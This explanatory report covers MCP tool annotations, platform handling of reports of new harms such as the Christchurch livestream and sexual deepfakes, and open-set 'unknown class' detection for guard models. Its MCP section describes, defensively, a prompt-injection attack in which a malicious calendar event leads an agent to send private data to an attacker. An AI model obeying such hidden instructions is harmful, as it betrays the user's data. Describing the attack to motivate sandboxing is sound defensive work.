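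The defaults appear to be unchanged in the current version of the specification, released on 28 July 2026. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the main changes, which include removing sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. This affects how requests travel rather than how servers describe tools. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. Later versions should follow every six months, and a proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later version.

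The defaults protect users less than the table suggests. The Model Context Protocol project says that many servers provide no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but show a warning before a tool deletes files. As of March 2026, no client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed the annotations when asking for approval.

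Applying the defaults strictly would also cause false alarms. A client would treat an unlabelled weather lookup as potentially destructive and might ask for confirmation every time. Developers of autonomous agents already see such requests as friction and prefer sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. Businesses that use MCP tend to want more annotations, and in March 2026 five proposals for new annotations or related features were open.

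Trust is a harder problem, because a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a developer reference page, sets a stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Most clients, however, trust any server the user has installed.

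Even accurate annotations can miss a danger that arises from a combination of tools. Researchers demonstrated an attack that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions hidden in content they read, so the text of an event can lead an agent to send private data to an attacker. An annotation describes only one tool and can't show what the others in use make possible, so the Model Context Protocol project advises developers to use network controls or sandboxing when they need a guarantee. A sandbox without network access stops a tool inside it from sending data out, even if the tool's label is false or missing.

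## How platforms misfiled or closed reports of new harms

A large social media platform receives more reports than its reviewers can read, so it needs a default action for the ones nobody reaches. In 2024, Meta's default for nearly every kind of report was to close it after 48 hours and leave the content up. Whether someone reads a report in time depends partly on how the platform categorises it, and the platform can misroute a report of a new harm at several points.

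### The path of a user report

The woman who received letters in her dead mother's voice would first choose a reason from a menu on a reporting form. If no reason fits, she can give up or pick a near match, such as harassment. Her choice may affect who sees the report. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation sends content to reviewers with the relevant subject expertise and language. A harassment specialist would look for threats and insults, which the letters don't contain.

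The platform then ranks the report by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, which would put the letters low in the queue. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), this ranking replaces review in order of arrival. The software may remove an item automatically when a violation is nearly certain. A report can also end here with no action, since Meta acknowledges that its technology settles some user reports without human review.

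Ranking reports by urgency works badly for a new harm that the software scores as mild or unlikely to break a rule. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and reviewers can read 600. If they work in order of arrival, they eventually read every report, but after 30 days the backlog is 12,000 reports and the wait is 20 days. If they work by rank, they read urgent reports at once but may never read one from the bottom 400, because more urgent ones keep arriving. Ranking is probably still the better choice for most harms.

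Meta could also close reports that nobody had reviewed. A report of anything except child sexual abuse material could close automatically after 48 hours without review if Meta's technology did not detect a high likelihood of a violation. Meta explained this rule in answer to questions from the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against its rulings on individual posts, for the decision *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). A low estimate of likelihood therefore both pushes a report down the queue and makes it eligible for closure.

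The user can appeal, but the appeal can time out in the same way. Meta trains its technology on reviewers' decisions, and a report that closes unread produces none, so the next report of the same harm is likely to get the same low score.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's taxonomy already covered this harm under its rules against terrorism and graphic violence, but the viewpoint was unfamiliar because the gunman filmed with a camera on his helmet. Neil Potts, a public policy director at Facebook, told British lawmakers that terror footage from this perspective "was a type of video we had not seen before" (Fortune, *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting*, 2019).

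A few days after the attack, Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for product management, gave a longer explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). He wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of examples of the content it should detect. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but live footage of this kind was rare.

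The software also had to distinguish a real attack from harmless videos that look similar, such as video game streams. Rosen warned that if it flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss the real emergency among them. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. With two million broadcasts, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, while a genuine attack might occur a few times a year.

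Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal Facebook review from June 2019, which a whistleblower later leaked. The review found that the livestream scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. Gizmodo gives neither the score nor the threshold, so it is unclear whether this was a near miss, which might have justified a lower threshold. The review also found that Facebook's systems could detect violence only after five minutes of broadcast.

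At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker said that Facebook's AI had not deemed footage of the shooting "gruesome enough". The footage probably scored low because it was unfamiliar and lacked the visual features that the classifier had learned to associate with violence, not because the classifier recognised the shooting and rated it as mild, as the quote suggests.

User reports could have made up for the classifier's failure, but no one reported the video during the 17-minute broadcast, which had fewer than 200 views. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Rosen explains that Facebook gave accelerated review to reports about live videos, because emergency services might still be able to help. In 2018 it had extended this to videos that had been live within the past few hours, but only if a user reported them for suicide. The first report on the Christchurch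 video and a number of later ones gave other reasons, so Facebook handled them under different procedures.

Facebook's content rules covered the attack as terrorism, but its list of reasons for accelerating a report on a recently live video included only suicide. Rosen attributes this to the company's focus on suicide prevention. Reports of every other emergency went into the default category and received ordinary review. Rosen doesn't say in the post which reasons the users chose or how long their reports waited.

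Faster review might not have helped much by then. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy of the video on a file-sharing site. Facebook removed the original, which had about 4,000 views, within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they appeared. Its software for matching known videos worked less well because people had edited the video, filmed it from their screens or recorded it again, producing more than 800 visually distinct versions.

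Some people proposed briefly delaying all live broadcasts, as some television stations do. Rosen rejected this because there were too many broadcasts and because a delay would also slow user reports, the signal that had been missing.

Facebook tried to fill the gap in its training data. Its *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) describes work with officials in the United States and Britain to obtain camera footage from police firearms training. The footage was also meant to help the software avoid flagging films and video games. The leaked review mentions body cameras, recreational shootings and military videos as further sources. Gizmodo reports that the time needed to flag a livestreamed shooting fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds.

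Facebook also let users report violence or terrorism with one click instead of several, and it added an internal "Terrorism" tag to track the reported videos. Rosen promised to consider adding to the reasons a report could get accelerated review.

The 12-second figure applies to a type of video that Facebook's engineers had deliberately collected by then, so, like Uber's simulation of its own crash, it is weak evidence about unfamiliar cases. Gizmodo lists several later broadcasts that Facebook failed to catch, including the shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and a bomb threat that ran for hours.

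### A deepfake report that closed unread

The police could alert Facebook to a mass shooting, but people who appear in sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos that sexualise a real person) often depend on the ordinary reporting system. The Oversight Board's 2024 decision concerns two such images.

The first image, on Instagram, showed a nude woman who resembled a public figure from India, seen from behind with her face visible. It came from an account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. A user reported it for pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The user then went to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta looked at the image, decided that leaving it up had been an error and removed it.

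The image had broken a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" in Meta's Bullying and Harassment policy. The Board thought users were unlikely to see such images as bullying. People who post them often want to build an audience, make money or send visitors to pornographic sites. The person who posted the second image said the aim was to entertain.

The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed, told the Board it had never heard of the rule. It had always reported explicit AI images under other policies, such as those on nudity and sexual exploitation. If specialists didn't know about the category, most users probably didn't either.

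The wrong category could also have led a reviewer to check only for pornography, the reason given in the report, and leave the image up. Meta told the Board that the image broke no nudity rule, because the policy banned fully nude close-ups of buttocks and this was not a close-up. In May 2024 Meta adopted a more cautious default for nudity, under which reviewers presume that an image is photorealistic if they can't tell. That would not have changed the result here, because the image wasn't a close-up.

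But the choice of category doesn't explain why the report closed. The 48-hour rule applied to every violation type except child sexual abuse material, so a bullying report could also have timed out. It might have ranked higher in the queue, but the decision doesn't show that it would have.

The second image resembled an American public figure. Meta's experts had already judged an identical copy to be a violation and added it to a media matching bank, a database for finding and removing copies of known images, so the system removed the new post automatically. When the person who posted it appealed, the system closed that appeal too. The timeout left each of Meta's initial decisions in place, whether Meta had removed the content or left it up.

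Meta had added the American image to the bank because media reports showed that it was spreading. Meta had seen no such reports about the Indian image, and added it only after the Board asked why it hadn't. The press rarely covers images of private people, so relying on media reports would seldom help them. A bank also can't recognise an image that is entirely new, and generative AI makes new images easy to produce.

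The Board recommended moving the rule into the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy and replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual". It also wanted Meta to use a broader term than "photoshop" and to treat signs of AI generation as evidence that the person had not consented. CBS News reported that Meta ruled out the word "non-consensual" and thought it would probably not move the rule. In October 2025 Meta added AI-generated imagery to its separate rule on non-consensual intimate imagery, but still required other evidence of a lack of consent.

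### One video under three policies

That requirement was central to the Oversight Board's next deepfake case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, decided in June 2026. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, an automated system identified the video as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review. A few days later two users reported it for pornography. No reviewer read their reports or the appeal that one of them filed.

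That user then told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend was not a public figure and had already closed her account. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts examined the video under three policies, found no violation and restricted it to adults.

The Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity policy bans nudity whether or not the person agreed to share it. Its definition of near nudity covers people whose genitals, buttocks or nipples are only partly hidden, for example by an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing. Meta judged that the woman's clothing did not meet that definition. But the video drew attention to her crotch, so Meta applied a milder rule that limits such content to users over 18.

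The Adult Sexual Exploitation policy bans non-consensual intimate imagery. To fall under the ban, the imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a suggestive pose, and there must be a sign that they did not consent. For this policy, Meta uses a broader definition of near nudity that includes lingerie and sleepwear, so the woman's clothing qualified.

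The video did not meet the policy's criterion for lack of consent because Meta had none of the three kinds of evidence it accepts: a vengeful context, an independent source such as the police or the media, or a report from the person depicted or someone with the same name. Meta told the Board it had no indication that the woman was "a real person". It also said the video would have broken the policy if she had reported it herself.

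The Bullying and Harassment policy still contained the rule on sexualised photoshop from the 2024 case. Under that rule, Meta needs no further evidence that such images are unwanted. But the image must show either a body that is nude or nearly nude, under the narrower definition, or a sexually suggestive pose. Meta's examples of suggestive poses include bending over in underwear, and Meta decided that the woman's movements did not qualify.

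| Policy | Did her clothing count as near nudity? | Did the policy require evidence of non-consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | No | No |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation | Yes | Yes, and Meta had none |
| Bullying and Harassment (sexualised photoshop) | No | No |

The only policy that covered her clothing was also the only one that required evidence of non-consent. The general nudity policy defines near nudity narrowly because, Meta told the Oversight Board, a broad definition would lead it to remove harmless content. The exploitation policy uses a broader definition because a narrow one would miss intimate pictures of people in lingerie, a common form of this abuse.

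Meta also had a reason to distrust reports from third parties, because it can't reliably verify that someone who claims to act for the person depicted has that person's permission. False claims could lead it to remove images that consenting adults had chosen to share. It therefore relies on the people depicted and on sources such as the police, the media and trusted partner organisations.

Meta's impersonation rules were not designed for a fake video of a private woman on another person's account. One rule prohibits accounts that pose as somebody else, and might apply to the man who wrote as his former partner's mother. Another can cover single posts, such as a scam that uses a celebrity's picture, but Meta enforces it only when someone escalates the case.

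The Board read the exploitation policy differently and found that the video met all its conditions. The setting appeared private and non-commercial, the woman was wearing lingerie, and in the Board's view AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". The Board objected that Meta had decided she was not real only because no user report indicated otherwise. Since she had closed her account, she was unlikely to find and report the video herself.

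This reading seems to fit the policy's purpose better than its wording. Meta's list of accepted signs of non-consent did not include AI generation, and the Board recommended adding AI-generated sexualised impersonation to it. The Board also relied on one user's word, and describes the video as "reportedly" AI-generated. In 2024 it considered presuming that all intimate imagery is non-consensual, but rejected the idea because Meta might then remove too much. Its 2026 position is narrower and applies only to AI-generated impersonations of real people.

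Part of the problem was that the original reports were labelled "pornography", which describes what a video shows but not whether the person in it is real or agreed to appear. The Board recommended adding a category for AI-generated sexualised impersonation, separate from harassment and nudity, to the standard reporting and appeal forms worldwide. Meta already had a special form with an option for deepfakes, but only for residents of Texas and Florida. The Board also wanted these reports to go to dedicated review channels. Without those channels, even a more accurately labelled report could sit in a queue and never be reviewed.

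Another recommendation would let users designate friends or relatives to report on their behalf. It would have helped this woman only if she had designated someone before closing her account. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider reports from people who recognise someone who has no account.

Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), a page last updated in September, lists all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility". But its text on the new sign of non-consent states that the proposal is not operationally feasible. Meta is concerned that people sometimes approve of AI images of themselves that show near nudity, and it enforces this policy strictly. It again raises the problem of verification for designated reporters. It is considering the separate reporting category, but says that any new category would have to fit its existing policies and reviewer training.

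### Separating category failures from unread reports

Facebook (2019) says people may see harmful content because the company finds it too late, takes too long to review it, makes a mistake, or never detects it or receives a report. A missing category can contribute to all four problems, so a delay or an unread report does not by itself show what went wrong.

In the 2024 case, Meta removed the Indian image under an existing rule once someone with the right knowledge saw it. The main failure was therefore in prioritization or staffing, although a badly placed rule may have contributed. In the 2026 case, Meta's experts watched the video and left it up. If the Board's reading is right, faster review under the same definitions would still have led to the wrong decision.

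Facebook's content rules were adequate in the Christchurch case, since it removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the police. But the classifier lacked suitable training data, nobody reported the broadcast while it was live, and too few kinds of report qualified for accelerated review. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time, and more would not have helped during the broadcast, because neither the software nor a user had sent them the video.

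Priority and staffing are harder to tell apart, because enough reviewers would get to even a low-ranked report, and the same staff would reach it sooner if it were ranked higher. According to CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law, Meta also uses a ranked queue for content it suspects it removed wrongly, and reviewers examine those cases only if they have capacity. The two deepfake decisions don't include the number of reports ranked above the unread ones, so they can't show whether more staff or a better ranking would have been cheaper.

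The Integrity Institute, whose members include current and former platform safety staff, submitted *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* as a public comment on the 2026 case. The comment criticises Meta's policies but emphasises the review queue. It calls the case a "pipeline failure" and recommends a dedicated queue in which people review reports of such impersonation within hours.

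According to the comment, several users had reported the video as non-consensual AI-generated impersonation, but according to the Board's decision, they reported it for pornography. The Board's account seems more reliable on this point because the Board had questioned Meta about the case. If users chose pornography because nothing closer was available, a new menu option could have sent their reports to more suitable reviewers. The option would add little if they had already named the harm, since Meta would have had the information it needed and ignored it.

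None of these cases shows how often platforms misfile or close reports of new harms. Christchurch drew attention because so many people died. The Board selects cases that raise wider issues, and users who report content can appeal to it only if they persist after Meta has left the content up. The cases could exaggerate the problem, because the Board picks serious failures, or miss much of it, because most people may give up after the first closure.

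In 2024 the Oversight Board made no general recommendation on closing reports automatically because it didn't have enough information about how Meta used the practice across its policies. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to read a random sample of closed reports and record harms that no rule covers. Facebook's prevalence figures can't replace this review because Facebook samples content in proportion to its views, so a letter with one reader would almost never be in the sample.

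## Adding an explicit unknown class

An unknown class is an output for inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A guard model with this class would be able to return "unknown" instead of "safe" or a named harm, and an operator could collect and read the inputs that received it. Most research on the idea concerns images. According to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), text has had less attention, and many text systems are still built as if their list of classes were complete.

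### Four ways to detect an unknown input

The simplest method is to label an input unknown when its top score falls below a threshold. In the earlier example of an invented platform, a threshold on softmax probability failed because the letters in the dead mother's voice and an ordinary fake profile both scored 97.6% for impersonation. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend using the logits, the raw scores before softmax, because softmax removes most of the information about how strongly the network responded. The highest logit was −1 for the fake profile and −51 for the letters, so a threshold of −10 would label only the letters unknown.

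A developer can also train an extra class. This requires a collection of leftovers, meaning examples that belong to none of the known classes. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, call the extra output a "garbage class". Leftovers usually outnumber the examples of any known class, so they weight each class $c$ by

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C N_c}$$

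where $N$ is the number of training examples, $C$ the number of classes including the extra one, and $N_c$ the number of examples in class $c$. With 10,000 examples and four classes, 7,000 leftovers would each have a weight of 0.36, while examples from a class of 1,000 would have a weight of 2.5.

A third method trains on the same leftover examples without adding an output for them. One version, the entropic open-set loss, gives each leftover example a target probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ known classes. A network with classes for impersonation, harassment and fraud would learn to assign a soup recipe a probability of one third for each. A threshold can then reject inputs whose highest probability is too low. Outlier exposure, a related method, also trains a classifier on outside examples, then uses its softmax scores to detect unknowns.

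Distance-based methods store a typical point for each known class and reject inputs too far from all of them. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) do the reverse with Cas-DC, a system described in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*. They train one network to push known examples away from examples outside the known classes, compute the average position of the outside examples, and reject any input too close to it. A second network, trained only on known classes, labels the remaining inputs.

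### OpenMax step by step

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, the first open-set method for deep networks. OpenMax replaces softmax, and developers can add it to a trained network without retraining, though they need a sample of unfamiliar inputs to tune its settings.

OpenMax starts from the network's scores for all the known classes, which together form an activation vector. For each class $j$, the developer averages the activation vectors of its correctly classified training examples. This average, $\mu_j$, represents the class's usual pattern of scores. A picture of a great white shark, for instance, also produces fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.

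The next step is to find out how far from the average a genuine member of the class can be. The developer measures the distance from each correctly classified example to $\mu_j$, keeps only the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiment), and fits a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values. The fitted curve gives the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for the class:

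$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}$$

Here $\tau_j$ shifts the curve, $\lambda_j$ stretches it and $\kappa_j$ sets its shape. $F_j$ is near 0 for typical members of the class and approaches 1 far from the average.

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class in place $i$ has score $v_i$ and receives the weight

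$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i(d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the input's distance from that class's average. Each score becomes $\omega_i v_i$, and the amounts removed add up to a score for the unknown class:

$$\hat{v}_0 = \sum_i v_i (1 - \omega_i)$$

Softmax then converts all the revised scores, including $\hat{v}_0$, into probabilities. The system rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

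Suppose a different network on the invented platform has an average activation vector for impersonation of (12, 7, 5), with scores ordered as impersonation, harassment and fraud. The letters score (7, 2, 0). Ordinary softmax gives them a 99.2% probability of impersonation, the same as an input at the average, but they are 8.7 units from the average. If no genuine impersonation example was nearly that far away, $F$ is practically 1. Suppose $F$ is also 1 for harassment and $\alpha$ is 3.

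| Class | Original score | Weight | Revised score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 7 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 4.6% |
| Harassment | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.7% |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | none | none | 5.33 | 93.2% |

A fake profile that scored (12, 7, 5) would keep its full score for impersonation and receive that label with a probability of 99.8%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network with 1,000 categories. They used 50,000 ordinary test images, 15,000 images from 360 categories the network had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but were optimised to produce confident labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no threshold. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, so its advantage on photographs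 of new objects was probably smaller than its overall advantage.

OpenMax depends on a few extreme examples per class. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, point out that when data are limited, the largest distances may misrepresent the class. Their alternative fits the curve to the scores each example receives for the classes it doesn't belong to, which provides many more data points. OpenMax also has trouble with close relatives of known classes. Bendale and Boult warn that it may fail to reject an unfamiliar kind of shark if the activations are too similar to those of a known shark.

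Methods that add an unknown class leave the treatment of rejected inputs to whoever runs the system. That choice matters, as the Tempe car showed when it labeled objects as unknown but still predicted that they would not move.

### A comparison on images

Brignac and Mahalanobis compared methods from all four families on standard image collections. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random image from a known class as more familiar than a random image from an unknown class. Guessing would score 50%. The CIFAR-10 test used six known classes and four unknown ones, and the Tiny-ImageNet test used 20 known and 180 unknown.

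| Method | Type | Saw real unknowns in training | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Threshold | No | 74.8 | 62.9 |
| Counterfactual images | Extra class, generated leftovers | No | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| Class anchor clustering | Distance | No | 71.6 | 54.5 |
| Outlier exposure | Outlier data | Yes | 93.5 | 72.2 |
| Cas-DC | Distance and outlier data | Yes | 97.5 | 72.4 |

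The two best methods had an advantage that no developer has with a new harm. Cas-DC trained on half of the unknown classes, so the test partly measured how well it recognised classes from its training. The results also depend heavily on how researchers train the underlying network. Vaze and colleagues reported 83.0% on Tiny-ImageNet for the maximum logit, 20 points more than Brignac and Mahalanobis measured for the same scoring rule with a different network.

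Bisgin and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They divided its categories into known classes, leftovers available for training, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. Training with the entropic loss improved almost every detection method they added to the network, including OpenMax. But most methods that worked well on the kinds of leftovers used in training did poorly on the unknown classes.

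This happens because training only requires the network to find some difference between the known classes and the leftovers it is shown. If a guard model's leftovers are recipes and homework questions, any feature that separates them from threats and scams is enough, and the letters may not have that feature. Softmax treats the extra class as one more region of the space, and a new input can fall into that region or any other. More varied leftovers reduce the problem, but Bendale and Boult note that nobody can train on every possible unknown.

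### Unknowns close to known classes

Vaze and colleagues built tests that controlled how much the unknown classes resembled the known ones. One test used a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They trained a network on 100 species and sorted the rest by how many attributes they shared with those 100. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on the least similar species and 79.3% on the more similar ones. On ImageNet, similar unknowns lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6.

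A network trained to distinguish known bird species learns to respond to bills, feet and plumage. A new species with the same bill and feet as a known one produces almost the same response. An operator could tighten the threshold until the system rejected the new species, but the system would then also reject unusual members of the known species.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unknowns from known data alone. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are unknown, the detector's overall risk is

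$$R = (1-\pi)R_{\text{in}} + \pi R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ measures its errors on known inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its errors on unknown ones. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this if the combinations include ones in which known and unknown data overlap. In some settings it is impossible even without overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

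Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and found conditions that avoid it. A lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use as much data as each case requires. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many possible known regions, and unknown inputs could lie in the gaps between the examples. Detection becomes learnable if unknown inputs are always more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from the known region. The detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example, because no unknown input can be that close, and reject everything else. As examples accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all known inputs.

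Garov and Chaudhuri add that existing methods may work better than the pessimistic theorems suggest because real data often have such helpful properties. A novel harm may lack them. The man's letters could be identical to letters a living mother might send, so the harmful and harmless cases overlap for a classifier that sees only the text.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across the standard image tests, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. The team then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied images and other routine techniques, and used its maximum logit to detect unknowns. Its AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet rose from the previously published 57.7% to 83.0%, slightly above the best specialised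 method with similar improvements.

They suggest calibration as the reason. In a well-calibrated classifier, low confidence means a high chance of error, and a more accurate network tends to be better calibrated. If the network also has low confidence on new classes, a confidence threshold will flag them.

Vaze and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they compared different kinds of network on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.88 for similar unknowns and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. An operator still has good reason to improve the ordinary classifier before buying a complicated detector. But Vaze and colleagues warn that open-set methods are far from perfect and that developers can't rely on them alone. Tests on text also give less support to the idea that accuracy is enough.

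### Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

The best-known test for text comes from work on chatbots that carry out a fixed set of tasks, such as transferring money. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150, a collection of 23,700 short requests. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 types in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking. The other 1,200 are out of scope, meaning they match none of the types. Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same style. Out-of-scope requests were laborious to collect because only about 69% of those written to be out of scope actually were.

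Larson and colleagues tested three approaches. One added a 151st class and trained it on out-of-scope examples. Another applied a threshold to the classifier's probability. The third used one stage to decide whether a request was in scope and a second to choose among the 150 types. The two-stage system had far fewer out-of-scope examples than in-scope ones, so the researchers either trained the first stage on only 1,000 in-scope requests or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model, as percentages.

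| Approach | Out-of-scope training examples | Accuracy on known requests | Recall on unknown requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Threshold | None | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Two stages, fewer in-scope examples | 250 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| Two stages, with Wikipedia | 250 + 14,750 | 96.0 | 40.4 |

BERT handled known requests almost perfectly but missed between 41% and 60% of the unknown ones. The chatbot platform Rasa, with an extra class and 250 examples, had the highest recall on unknown requests of any system, at 66%, but its accuracy on known requests was lower, at 90.9%. Adding 150 relevant examples helped BERT's extra class a great deal. The Wikipedia sentences, which are plentiful but don't resemble what people ask a chatbot, raised recall for three weaker classifiers and lowered it for BERT and one other strong model.

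Larson and colleagues considered wrongful rejection a minor problem because the user can rephrase the request, so they measured recall. A social media user can't fix the problem so easily when a platform holds their post for review.

Other researchers have sometimes removed the out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on a system that groups texts into categories, keeps them as a "none" class and notes that two earlier studies of the same task dropped them. A method can look good on CLINC150 if it isn't tested on the requests that fit no category.

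### Language models with a list of labels

Newer language models can detect out-of-scope requests without training on the list of labels. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 150 labels of CLINC150 and let it answer "out of scope". Haiku caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained on the data, caught 58.1%. Haiku was less accurate on requests that did fit a label, at 89.2% compared with RoBERTa's 96.0%.

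Haiku's higher recall came with more false alarms. The published F1 scores imply a precision of about 84% for Haiku and 98% for RoBERTa. That means Haiku rejected roughly 160 of the 4,500 known requests in the test, and RoBERTa rejected about ten.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) compared BERT-type models with large language models. The BERT-type models were the best at detecting out-of-scope remarks, although they were the worst at classifying in-scope ones. The large language models did better with a shorter list of labels in the prompt. A guard model with a long and detailed taxonomy might therefore be worse at detecting content that fits none of its categories.

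A model that writes its labels as text can also make up labels that aren't on its list, without being asked to. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), the largest of the models trained to label customer messages did this in 100 of 39,172 cases. Most of the new labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", but the study counts them as errors because software can't match them to the taxonomy. An operator looking for gaps in a taxonomy could save such labels and read the messages that led to them.

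### When the right answer is "none of the above"

Researchers can remove the correct answer from any multiple-choice exam to test whether a model recognizes that none of the remaining answers fits. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" and tested 28 language models. Scores typically fell by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. *None of the Others* (2025) reports drops of between 10% and 92.5%, depending on the model.

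Some of these questions may have had another defensible answer left among the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a clinician check each altered question for this problem. On the 68 medical questions that passed, all six models did worse than on the originals, with scores falling by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama-3.3-70B. In *RealFin* (2026), a test with finance questions that leave out necessary information, most models still tried to answer, although one small finance model did well.

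Later models do better but still make the mistake. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions, told models to abstain if no option was valid, and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly and abstained on 88.4% of the altered ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%. Ignorance explains little of the gap, because GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases on altered versions of questions it had always answered correctly. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini answered 94.0% of the originals correctly but abstained on only 53.5% of the altered ones.

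The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash wrongly chose an option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 9.1% when the prompt also explained that there might be no valid option. Quadrupling the penalty had almost no effect. A guard's prompt should therefore probably state that a harmful message may match nothing on the list.

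Training also helps, but not in every case. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so the model had partly learned to choose the option more often.

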